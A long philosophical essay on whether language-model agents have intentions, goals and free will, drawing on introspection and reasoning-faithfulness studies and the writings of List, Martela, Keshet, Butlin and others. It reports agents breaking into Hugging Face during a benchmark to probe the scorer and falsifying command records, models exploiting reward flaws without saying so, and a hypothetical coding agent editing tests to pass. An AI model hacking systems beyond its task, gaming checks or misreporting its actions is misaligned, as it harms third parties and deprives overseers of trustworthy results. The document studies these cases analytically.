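An agent who acts intentionally can usually tell what she meant to do from what she did by accident. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model can do something similar. He showed models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

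A model could get this right just by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" was an odd thing to say. To test whether it did, Lindsey added the pattern of activity that represents "bread" to the model's internal activity at a point before the planted word. The text stayed the same, but the model tended to accept the word as its own. He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested. Adding the same pattern after the planted word, while the model was reading the question, had no similar effect.

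Some models seem to use an earlier internal state when they report whether they meant a word. Lindsey calls this state an intention, meaning a representation of the word the model was about to produce. He suggests that the model compares this predicted word with the one that appeared. Pacherie's account of movement includes a similar comparison, between the predicted result and the feedback. That comparison may also produce people's feeling that they did something.

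Like that feeling, it can be mistaken. The model accepted responsibility for a word it hadn't produced and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. At most, it correctly reported that "bread" had been on its mind beforehand.

The experiment comes closer to Anscombe's idea than asking a chatbot for its reasons, because the model's report depended on something other than observing its output. But Anscombe had in mind a person's knowledge of what he is doing and why, whereas the model reported on a single word after the fact. Lindsey also warns that he used few prompts, that such interventions never occur in training, and that a pattern extracted for "bread" may also carry other meanings.

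In a related experiment, Lindsey asked models whether they noticed an artificially added "thought". Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named it only about 20% of the time, though it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without one. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open-source models and found that they could tell something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably say what. The models tended to name common, concrete words instead. This is another reason for caution, though it doesn't overturn the "bread" result, which came from a different test. A system that can detect that its activity was odd, without knowing how, would be an unreliable source of information about its own aims.

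### How hard a model tries

An intention should guide an agent's choice of means to an end and also keep it working until the job is finished. Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere measured something close to this persistence in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They asked how far a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given, which is different from how well it performs.

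Their tasks were set in a simulated world of blocks. In one, for example, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from blocks whose heights it could measure only imprecisely. The researchers first tested parts of the job separately, such as estimating a height or carrying out a plan. From these results they calculated how well the model would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 60 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 100, and the model builds one of 90. It has then achieved 30 of the 40 centimetres it could have gained over random choices, or 75%.

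Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not make full use of their abilities. For instance, a model that could measure accurately might take too few measurements. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouragement in the prompt made only a moderate difference.

A shortfall does not show that a model had no intention to build the tower, because people also make half-hearted efforts at things they intend to do. But the results make it harder to infer a model's aims from its abilities. When the coding agent leaves the program broken, we can't assume that it was unable to repair it or that it had decided not to, because it may have stopped trying too soon. Developers have replaced all the models in these experiments, and the agents of 2026 can keep working for far longer, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

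### Stated reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the coding agent had written "I can't find the bug, so I'll change the test to get a pass", most people would have no doubt that it changed the test intentionally. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the written reasoning mentions what actually influenced the model.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models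 in settings where a planted flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A coding agent's not stating a reason for changing a test is therefore weak evidence that it had none. Unfaithful reasoning of this sort may itself be a sign of planning. *What's the plan?* points out that if a model writes a justification for an answer that somebody suggested, it must already be considering that answer before it starts the justification.

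People also give reasons that had little to do with what they did. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Asked why, none mentioned its position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People didn't notice most of the swaps, and they explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. The model did something very similar when it explained why it had said "bread".

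The shopper was still choosing a pair of stockings intentionally. She was wrong about why she preferred that pair, but she knew that she was choosing one and what she had been asked to do. Models also misreport the causes of their answers, but this doesn't show that they lack intentions, since by the same reasoning people would lack them too. It does show that a stated reason needs outside support, whether it comes from a person or a model.

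Unlike the shopper's explanation, which she produced afterwards, a model's written reasoning becomes part of the input for its next step, so it can help cause what it describes. Researchers can test this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues did so in 2023, the effect varied widely between tasks. Researchers could delete the coding agent's sentence about changing the test and let the run continue from there. If the agent then changed the test just as often, the sentence described the process but wasn't needed for it.

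### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI first said the agents had taken test solutions from the company's database because they were focused on solving the benchmark. In August, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave a different motive. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys".

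Their best evidence is that the agents already had a way to work out the answers before the attack began. According to the investigators, the agents did not hand the answers in because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each one and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's set-up included no such check, so they could have passed by handing the answers in. Cotra told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that after the agents had the answers, they kept coordinating and turned to the system that would score them.

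This was close to an accidental version of Ward and colleagues' test. The agents kept going even though they could already get the answers, which they would have had no need to do if getting the answers had been their whole reason. That counts heavily against the first account, but it supports the second less directly, because other aims would also have kept them going. To support the second account, the investigators relied on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

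Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. There was far too much text for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no lies but couldn't rule them out. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified records of commands, apparently as small trials. OpenAI also limited how much of the reasoning the investigators could quote, so they paraphrased some of it.

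The most serious gap is that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the main model, an internal research model that the company had since locked away. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of it. Outside researchers therefore couldn't change one condition, for example by telling the agents that no one would check their methods, and see whether the agents still attacked.

It is also unclear whose motive the statement describes. About 700 agents joined in. According to the investigators, many did so because they thought it would help the others cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. Such an agent might have no interest in the scorer itself. One prominent coordinator lost interest when the others found nothing useful to its own task, which suggests that the attack was only a means for it. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, and it may just have run out of its allowance.

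The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour. METR had already urged companies to look into that question, and The Decoder put the word "motives" in quotation marks when it reported the proposal. Whether the quotation marks are needed depends on the theory of action:

- For Dennett, the statement is literally true if crediting the agents with this aim explains and predicts what they did better than the alternatives. The evidence supports it fairly well.
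- A causal theorist needs an internal state that represents learning about the scorer and that guided the attack in the right way. The written reasoning makes this plausible, but nobody intervened on it, as Anthropic's researchers did with the rhyme.
- For Anscombe, it matters that the reasoning came with the action and not after it, and that it set out means and ends. She would still ask whether it expressed what the agents knew they were doing or was one more output alongside the rest.
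- For Barandiaran, the agents had nothing at stake. Passing the benchmark was somebody else's standard, so the statement describes where a series of operations led and not what anybody was after.
- For Steward, no transcript could be enough, because it can't show that the agents, and not the earlier state of the computers, settled what happened.

### Is a written plan a commitment?

On Bratman's account, intentions end deliberation, persist, prompt further planning and exclude conflicting options. The evidence that language models have such intentions is strongest for how they choose means to a goal. Researchers have changed a model's internal goal within a line of verse and found that the means changed with it. The evidence over longer periods is mostly observational, but the July transcripts contain a good deal of it.

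For example, the agents used the word "hold" to ask one another to leave a shared resource alone. One noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to keep observing it. An intention is supposed to exclude options in this way. Another agent had prepared a way to pass information about the scorer to the others after its own run ended. Shortly before finishing, it estimated that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit, and it removed what it had prepared. This also fits Bratman's account, in which a rational agent reconsiders a plan when it finds a good enough reason.

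A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that there was any commitment. A shopping list also persists, excludes some purchases and guides the shopper's next step, but it isn't committed to buying milk. In a language-model agent, the plan is largely text that the program feeds back to the model at each step. Deleting that text may remove the plan, and inserting "I have decided to change the test" may lead the model to carry on as though it had made that decision. In July, the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with more of its allowance left, which took over the research. A person can't transfer her resolve to someone else by handing over her notes.

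The sceptic is right about the text, but when a person writes "phone the dentist" in her diary, her commitment isn't in the written words either. It is hers because she treats the matter as settled when she reads the entry, and would be puzzled to find one in someone else's handwriting. The functionalist can likewise say that the machine's commitment lies in the whole system's tendency to treat certain text as settled and to reopen the question only for a good reason. On this view, the inserted line is a fair test, because a system with commitments of its own should resist a planted decision that doesn't fit the rest of what it was doing. Some models pass a version of this test for a single word when they disown "bread", though Lindsey could get them to accept the word as their own by planting the thought as well. Keeping track of a decision through several days of work is much harder.

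If the coding agent stops editing the test once the result no longer depends on it, we have good reason to say that it edited the test in order to get a pass, at least if intentions are states that play a certain role. Showing that it meant to deceive the programmer would take a separate experiment. If a stray sentence in its notes would have made it drop the plan or adopt the opposite one, it had an aim at that moment but hardly a commitment.

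## Whether anything is up to a machine

The coding agent that changed the test could, it seems, have kept looking for the bug. If the programmer had run it again from the start, it might well have done so, because what a language model writes depends partly on chance. Whether this makes the edit *up to* the agent, in the sense relevant to freedom, depends on where the chance enters and whether freedom requires chance at all.

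### How a language model picks a word

Given the text so far, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a number that a developer or user sets. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

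Suppose the coding agent has written "I'll change the", and only two continuations are plausible, "code" with a score of 2 and "test" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so "code" gets a probability of 7.39/10.11, or about 0.73, and "test" gets about 0.27. At temperature 0.5, the formula doubles both scores, so the probabilities become about 0.88 and 0.12. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "code" approaches 1. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the highest-scoring token instead, which engineers call greedy decoding.

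*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes two other common settings. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent would never write "test" here, even at temperature 1.

Small chances of drawing a less likely token add up over a long task. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps, the chance that every draw picks it is about 0.37. Many of the resulting differences are harmless, such as "repair" instead of "fix", but one unlikely word can change the course of the whole run.

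### Where the chance comes from

The draw usually relies on a pseudo-random generator, which applies a fixed rule to a starting number called the seed. A toy generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12. Dividing each by 16 gives draws between 0 and 1. If the program writes "code" whenever the draw is below 0.73, the first six draws give "code" and the seventh, 0.75, gives "test". Anyone who starts from 7 gets the same sequence. Real generators use far larger numbers, but they also produce the same sequence every time they start from the same seed.

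A physical noise source need not produce the same sequence twice. It might measure electrical noise in a circuit, or whether a photon passes through a half-silvered mirror. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing earlier determines which way the photon goes, although on some other interpretations something does. Many computers combine the two methods, taking a seed from physical noise and then following a fixed rule.

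Outputs can also vary because a company's servers process many requests together. The grouping can change the order in which the servers add numbers, and therefore how they round the results. The same prompt can then produce different text even at temperature 0. This variation is hard to predict, but the state of the servers and the requests they receive presumably determine it.

### What an incompatibilist would have to find

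According to Steward's agency incompatibilism, something acts only if it settles a matter that earlier events left open. If a coding agent's program, fixed random seed and inputs together guarantee each word it produces, the agent settles nothing. If it gets its random numbers from photons instead, the next word may really be open until the number is drawn. But settling requires more than openness, so connecting a program to a source of photons doesn't make the program an agent.

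Engineers could record a day's draws from the photon device and play them back the next day to an identical copy of the agent with the same task. The original and the copy would compute the same scores and write the same words, but the words would be open beforehand only on the first day. Steward would have to say that the copy did not act. She would have little reason to say that the original did, because the program itself contributed the same things on both days.

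Van Inwagen illustrated the luck objection by imagining that God replays the universe. Engineers can actually run this experiment on the program by restoring its exact state just before it writes "code" or "test" and letting it continue 1,000 times with fresh random draws. At temperature 1, about 730 runs would go one way and 270 the other, and nothing in the agent would explain why a particular run went as it did.

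*The libertarian predicament* finds a similar fault in many theories of human freedom. Libertarians believe that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. The paper argues that libertarians who accept the causal theory of action and then add indeterminism to it cannot explain why the addition is needed. It recommends agency incompatibilism instead. Attaching a noise source to a finished program adds indeterminism in the same way.

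An incompatibilist would therefore have to find a machine that, as a whole and not through a component, resolves the openness by exercising a power it could have refrained from using. It is unclear what evidence would show that. A machine that settled which word to write and a machine that let a photon determine the word could produce the same 730 and 270 runs. The incompatibilist has the same difficulty with cats, but she already believes that cats are agents.

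### Putting randomness to use

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, tries to explain how a whole organism could control its own randomness. In *Free Agents* (2023) he argues that evolution produced creatures that make real choices. *BI 175 Kevin Mitchell*, a Brain Inspired podcast episode about the book, summarises his view that indeterminacy made free will possible in the first place but isn't necessary for ongoing free will, and that the brain can use its own randomness when it needs to.

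Dennett had suggested in 1978 how such an arrangement might work. Nautilus' *The noise none of us can live without* quotes the passage, in which a partly undetermined process in the brain generates considerations when someone faces an important decision, and the agent rejects the irrelevant ones. Chance then affects what occurs to her, but she still judges what to do about it.

In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) defends his position against the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky, who accepts that there is chance at the quantum level but thinks our history and present mental states still fix everything we do. Mitchell asks us to imagine feeding a country's constitution, laws and precedents into an algorithm that returns the right sentence for every convicted person. He argues that this couldn't work because how much each factor matters depends on the case, and there are too many possible combinations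 to rank in advance. People in unfamiliar situations have to work out on the spot what matters most, and often several options look equally good and they just have to pick one. Mitchell thinks a person's deciding consists in doing this work.

This is a good argument against a machine with a preset weight for each consideration, but language models don't work like that. Their internal settings are fixed while they answer, but they use those settings to calculate how much each part of a given text should influence the rest. So a fixed procedure can produce weightings that nobody stated in advance.

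Mitchell also says that our decision-making could be deterministic only if the neural and physical processes underneath were. Computers are a counterexample to the general principle. Voltages in a chip fluctuate, but its circuits read everything above one level as a 1 and everything below another as a 0, so the fluctuations almost never affect the result. Mitchell himself notes that noisy components could yield a fixed outcome if some higher-level constraint were at work, and chip designers have built in such a constraint.

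Brains seem to differ from computers in where randomness enters. According to Rolls, in *Noise in the brain, decision-making, determinism, free will, and consciousness*, randomness in when neurons fire makes the brain operate, in effect, as a non-deterministic system, and contributes to probabilistic decisions. Engineers keep noise out of almost everything a computer does and allow it in the random draw, whereas in a brain it affects the processes that weigh the options.

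A programmer could narrow this gap by having a program raise its temperature when it is stuck and lower it when it has to copy an account number. Or the program could write ten plans at a high temperature, check them and keep one, which closely resembles Dennett's arrangement. It would be hard to deny that such a program puts randomness to use.

Mitchell has other grounds for denying that it is an agent. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, give eight criteria that together would justify calling a whole system the cause of what it does. Low-level indeterminacy is only one of them. Others include doing the physical work that keeps the system distinct from its surroundings and being active without waiting for a stimulus. Even a system that met all eight might lack free will, which Potter and Mitchell think also requires the capacity to reason about one's own reasons.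 A language-model agent may have something like that capacity, but it doesn't maintain itself, so a better source of noise would bring it hardly any closer to being an agent in Mitchell's sense.

### List's three conditions

Compatibilists can do without an open future, and in a recent survey almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reports that figure and proposes judging machines by the conditions he uses for people:

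- intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- alternative possibilities: there is more than one thing it could do;
- causal control: those states make the difference to what it does.

Some compatibilists think a person can choose freely without being able to do otherwise. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" and still seems to have chosen freely. List thinks Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values.

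A program that follows fixed rules doesn't seem to have alternatives. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. If we specify every number in the computer that runs the coding agent, including the random seed, only one continuation is possible. But we can also describe the agent as believing that a test has failed and wanting all the tests to pass. Many low-level states fit that description, and some lead the agent to repair the program while others lead it to alter the test. Given only its state at the level of agency, the agent could do either. List holds that this is the level that matters for free will, because it is where choices and options appear in our explanations.

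An incompatibilist will object that leaving out details doesn't create real alternatives. If we say only that somebody tossed a coin, our description allows for heads or tails, even if the exact spin made heads inevitable. List can answer that the coin has no goals, so it fails the condition of intentional agency. He also points out that economists who explain what a shopper bought assume that she could have bought something else, and he thinks we should accept what our best explanations assume. This is a reasonable policy, but a determinist could still regard the shopper's options as a useful simplification.

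On List's account, neither the temperature nor the seed matters in itself. An agent at temperature 0 has alternatives as long as its beliefs and goals don't fix its next move. Something below the level of beliefs and goals must then determine the move, perhaps a comma in the prompt. If a comma determines whether the agent repairs the program or alters the test, the agent has alternatives, but its goals don't control which one it takes. So the luck objection applies at the higher level too, just as it does when a photon determines the choice.

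We can check for this using the condition of causal control. In List's example, he raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote "yes". Without that intention he wouldn't have raised it, and with the same intention in similar circumstances he would have raised it again. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to be the difference-maker. We could test the coding agent by running it with many seeds and trivial changes to the wording. If it altered the test in 97 of 100 runs when its goal was a pass, and in 2 of 100 when its goal was a working program, the goal would be making the difference. If it altered the test in about half the runs whatever its goal was, random sampling or the wording would be making the difference. In Anthropic's experiment on rhymes, the planned word was a difference-maker of the right kind, since replacing it changed the line that led up to that word.

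List doesn't conclude that any present system has free will. He thinks we should attribute it to a system only if treating the system as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the move it values most, but a rule that assigns a next position to each position explains its play equally well. If an AI system were too complex for anyone to explain in practice without mentioning choices, he thinks the case for its free will would be like the case for ours. A system that waits for prompts could still qualify, since its agency might be dormant between them, like a hibernating animal's.

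It is hard to say which side of this line a language model falls on. "Compute the scores and draw a token" is as short a rule as the chess computer's, but we can predict almost nothing about what the model will write from it. Someone might also worry that a model would lose its free will as soon as researchers learned to trace its workings. List avoids that result by treating an explanation's success as evidence of choice, much as the success of theories of gravity is evidence of gravity. Better tools would then change our evidence but not the model's freedom. But it becomes less clear what the explanation's success is evidence of, beyond the system being complicated.

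List holds that free will requires neither unpredictability nor consciousness. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it. *Free will as structured unpredictability* instead defines free will as "autonomous choice beyond deterministic prediction", provided the choice is also meaningful. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites research in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. This is some evidence against List's claim to capture the commonsense idea of free will, though common sense could be mistaken about robots.

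### Martela's verdict on existing agents

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applies the same conditions in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025). He argues that language models equipped with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans have *functional* free will. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two cases. One is Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft. It uses a language model to propose tasks and write short programs for them, and stores the programs that work. The other is "Spitenik", an imaginary killer drone with the abilities of today's uncrewed aircraft. Martela says we have to assume such agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

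Voyager is a fairly good case for intentional agency, because what it attempts next depends on what it has already found and learned to make. Van Lier, who thinks little is up to a system when people prescribe what it does, would at least have to consider that Voyager proposes its own tasks. But we can predict that Voyager will make a better pickaxe from its goal and the materials it has. Adding that it could have done something else doesn't seem to improve the prediction. List would say that explaining an act by a goal already presupposes options, and Martela's argument works only if List is right about that. The drone example adds less support, because Martela stipulated what the drone can do.

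List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but objects to the word "functional" because it may suggest that machines have a lesser substitute for some physical kind of free will. List thinks free will exists only at the level of agency, for people as well.

### Does sampling exclude choosing?

*Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) also attributes a limited form of free will to leading language models, on the ground that they respond to reasons. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, argues that they don't respond to reasons. He says moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent must be able to take its actions as its own and must have states that mean something to the agent itself, unlike a thermometer's reading, which means something only to people. Keshet identifies free will, in the sense relevant to responsibility, with this kind of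 agency and denies that language models have it.

He thinks chance doesn't help them, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". When a model gives different answers to the same prompt, the difference comes from random sampling, not from weighing alternatives. He says much the same of models that write several answers and keep the most common one, since they too select statistically and don't recognise anything as a reason.

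Keshet is right about the draw, as even Steward could agree. But if a language model ever chooses anything, it must do most of the choosing while it computes the scores, and at temperature 0 there is no draw. So Keshet also needs a reason to deny that computing the scores could be deliberation. The reason he gives in his abstract is that these models' operation is "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings learned from data".

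That description might also fit a brain. If Rolls is right about neural noise, a neuroscientist with perfect instruments might be able to say how likely a woman is to do each thing next, given any state of her brain and senses. She might have a 0.73 chance of telling the truth and a 0.27 chance of lying, and those chances would partly reflect what she has learned. In Schurger's model of Libet's task, a random fluctuation determines when a person moves. If being a learned probabilistic mapping ruled out choice, the woman would never choose anything.

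Keshet doesn't want that conclusion. He says that free will doesn't depend on indeterminism, and he allows that states with meaning of their own may be physical. The woman can therefore be a probabilistic mechanism and still act freely, if her states mean something to her and she owns what she does. So calling a language model a probabilistic mechanism isn't enough to show that it can't act freely. Keshet has to show separately that its states mean nothing to it and that it doesn't own what it does.

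Keshet's evidence about meaning is that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for understanding or truth. But training could still produce understanding, just as natural selection rewards leaving descendants and yet produced brains that understand things. List quotes the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that beliefs might well help a model predict text. Keshet's description of training is also incomplete, because he says that sampling plays no part in it. Developers of reasoning models now have a model sample its own attempts at a problem, then reinforce the ones that succeed. This doesn't show that the models understand anything, but their training no longer consists only of predicting what somebody else wrote.

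Keshet also makes a stronger argument, that symbols connected only to other symbols can't acquire meaning for the system that uses them. He adds that models which also take in images and sound still rely mainly on text. The argument doesn't depend on probability. It wouldn't apply to people, who learn what "cup" means partly by handling cups, and it wouldn't obviously apply to a robot that learned the same way.

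As for ownership, Keshet says that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, but someone who notices can give up one claim and still stand by that decision a week later. A current model can usually resolve the contradiction if a user shows it both statements, but the resolution doesn't carry over to its next conversation unless something stores it. The models that disowned a planted word on the basis of an earlier internal state are a small exception to Keshet's claim that outputs involve no self-reference, though disowning a word is much easier than keeping a promise. His best reason for denying that anything is up to a language model is that its commitments don't last, and that reason would be just as good if the model never sampled.

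## Whose goals an artificial system pursues, and which thing pursues them

Even a system whose commitments don't outlast a conversation may pursue a goal during it. But a user supplied the task, and developers trained the model to carry out such tasks, so the goal may be theirs rather than the system's. It is also unclear what "the system" is, because a single trained model can take part in thousands of conversations at once.

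### Do machines only express their makers' agency?

The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that machines are unlikely to become agents. Like Barandiaran, they trace an organism's goals to its need to keep itself alive. A machine can't keep itself going or make its own parts, so they conclude that when it seems to act, the agency belongs to the people who created it. They also attribute any harm it does entirely to its designers and users.

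Some writers ask who would judge whether an AI system's "action" had succeeded. A bacterium that swims into poison fails by its own standard, but when a translation program produces the wrong word, only the reader is worse off.

Soto and Sonnenschein require more than self-maintenance, however. They say that organisms come from earlier organisms, which would exclude a protocell that chemists built from scratch and, taken strictly, the first cells on Earth. They also say that we can't separate what an organism does from its particular materials, whereas a hammer can be wood or steel and software can move from one computer to another. That may be true of being alive, but they need a further argument to show that it is true of acting.

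We also can't infer whose agency something is from where its goal came from, as the courier with somebody else's parcel shows. Sometimes the makers never had the goal that their machine pursues. The developers of the video-game program wanted it to get the coin, but it learned to run to the right-hand end with or without the coin. Their choices explain why it learned to do this, but it could not have been expressing their aim when it ran past the coin, because they had no such aim.

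### Going beyond the task

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency because they work within "the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". A bacterium, by contrast, keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive.

AI systems no longer always keep to their assigned tasks. According to the outside investigators, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to find out how a benchmark's scorer worked, and nobody had asked them to.

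It doesn't follow that the agents had generated a goal of their own. They expected the scorer to fail them for cheating, so understanding it could have been a means to passing, which was already their goal. Similarly, a courier might depart from her instructions by climbing over a locked gate to deliver a parcel. Or perhaps training had rewarded something slightly different from what OpenAI intended. In that case the agents had a goal that nobody meant them to have, but it was still derived, because it came from training and not from any need of theirs. We can learn how well instructions controlled a system from its departure from them, but very little about where its goal came from.

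The contrast with the bacterium is also weak because a bacterium can't reconsider whether to survive, which makes its objective at least as fixed as a program's. The difference must be that the bacterium's goal comes from its own upkeep, as defenders of the self-maintenance view require.

Formosa and colleagues have a better argument that AI systems lack *autonomy*, which in their sense requires being able to examine one's values and make them one's own. They compare AI systems, which get their "values" from training and feedback and can't critically revise them, to people who grew up under severe oppression and took over the values imposed on them. They also borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has too few options to direct his own life. But he still acts when he drinks, and the oppressed person acts when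 she does what she was brought up to do. So someone can lack autonomy in this demanding sense and still have agency.

### Goals from a history of learning

A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive and reproduce. Nobody had to intend this. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that learning from outcomes can give a machine goals in much the same way.

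A heart has a function but is not an agent, so he has to explain why the machine has goals and the heart does not. He does so by comparing two kinds of training. AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. The training procedure compared each guess with the correct label and then adjusted the program slightly. AlexNet's answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it couldn't learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow. It therefore has the function of classifying pictures, but no goal.

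The other program learned to play Atari video games from the score. It was not told which moves were correct, and each move affected what it saw next. Suppose that going left earns 2 points and then nothing, while going right earns nothing but leads to a place where the next move earns 10. If the program counts a reward one step later at nine-tenths of its value, it first learns that the last move is worth 10, and then that going right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. It now goes right because of what that move leads to. We can explain the whole sequence of moves by what it contributes to the score, and for Butlin this is what it takes for the program to have a goal.

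Something can persist because of its effects without having those effects as its function. In an example Butlin takes from Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin is more confident about learning, partly because natural selection or a designer gave learning a function of its own. Soto and Sonnenschein could object that if a designer gave learning its function, the agency is still the designer's. But the designers only set up the learning and the reward. If they reward a coding agent whenever the tests pass, training will strengthen whatever gets the tests to pass, including changing them. The agent then has a goal that conflicts with what its designers wanted, so it is hard to attribute its pursuit of that goal to their agency.

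In 2022 Butlin judged that a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs during that training never affect its later inputs. Developers now also reward models for completing long tasks, in which each command a model gives affects its later inputs. This training seems to meet his condition, so language-model agents that receive it probably have goals in his sense.

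Butlin thinks agency depends on how a system learned, so he counts the Atari program as an agent even after its developers have stopped its learning. He denies that a second program is an agent if it makes all the same moves but learned them one by one from a list of correct answers. He even accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. This is hard to accept, since the replica would plan a train journey just as well as the original. It may be better to treat a history of learning as one way of acquiring goals than as a requirement for having them.

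### A sheepdog and a robot that repairs itself

For centuries shepherds bred the dogs that worked best with sheep. A collie's urge to circle a flock exists because other agents had a use for it, so it is about as derived as a goal can be. Yet the dog, not its breeders, herds the sheep. A pet collie may try to round up children, although this gets it no food and nobody wants it to.

Soto and Sonnenschein could say that the collie is an agent because it keeps itself alive, and that the breeders only changed what an existing agent likes to do. This is plausible, but it means that a goal from outside can belong to an agent, so their case against machines would have to rest on self-maintenance alone. The collie is also a problem for Butlin, because his stated condition requires learning. A puppy's first untaught crouch in front of a sheep would therefore not be an action, although he says elsewhere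 that the right kind of selection might also give rise to goals.

Suppose a robot finds its own power, notices when a joint is wearing out and replaces it with one it has made from scrap metal, so that no factory helps to keep it in existence. Suppose also that without this constant work it would soon fall apart. The robot then appears to maintain itself in the way that Mossio requires of an agent, even if engineers wrote its repair program line by line. Its goal of staying in working order would be derived, but the robot itself would fall apart if it failed to achieve that goal.

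Soto and Sonnenschein would presumably still exclude the self-repairing robot for its materials and its history. Butlin would exclude it because a program that follows its programmers' plan has learned nothing. He could accept a robot that had learned to repair itself by trial and error, but he would have equally good reason to accept one that had learned to stack boxes.

The dog and the robot both suggest that a goal can come from someone else and still be the system's own. The case is weaker for current AI agents than for either, because their goals come from someone else and nothing happens to the agents if they fail. The lack of consequences matters only if having a goal requires having something at stake, and the objection that the goals came from us doesn't help settle whether it does.

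Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, propose separate words for the two sides of this dispute. They call a system *agentic* if it gives the impression of pursuing goals autonomously, as language-model agents do, and *agential* if it is fully autonomous and produces and maintains itself. They say that arguably only organisms are agential at present. Tools that don't give the impression of agency are *non-agentic*.

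The distinction helps prevent the usual confusion over the word "agent". But its definition of "agential" assumes the self-maintenance view, so it can't be an argument for that view. It also has no separate category for systems with goals in Butlin's sense. Both a program that learned to pursue a high score and a scripted program that made the same impression on its users would be agentic.

### One job, four copies

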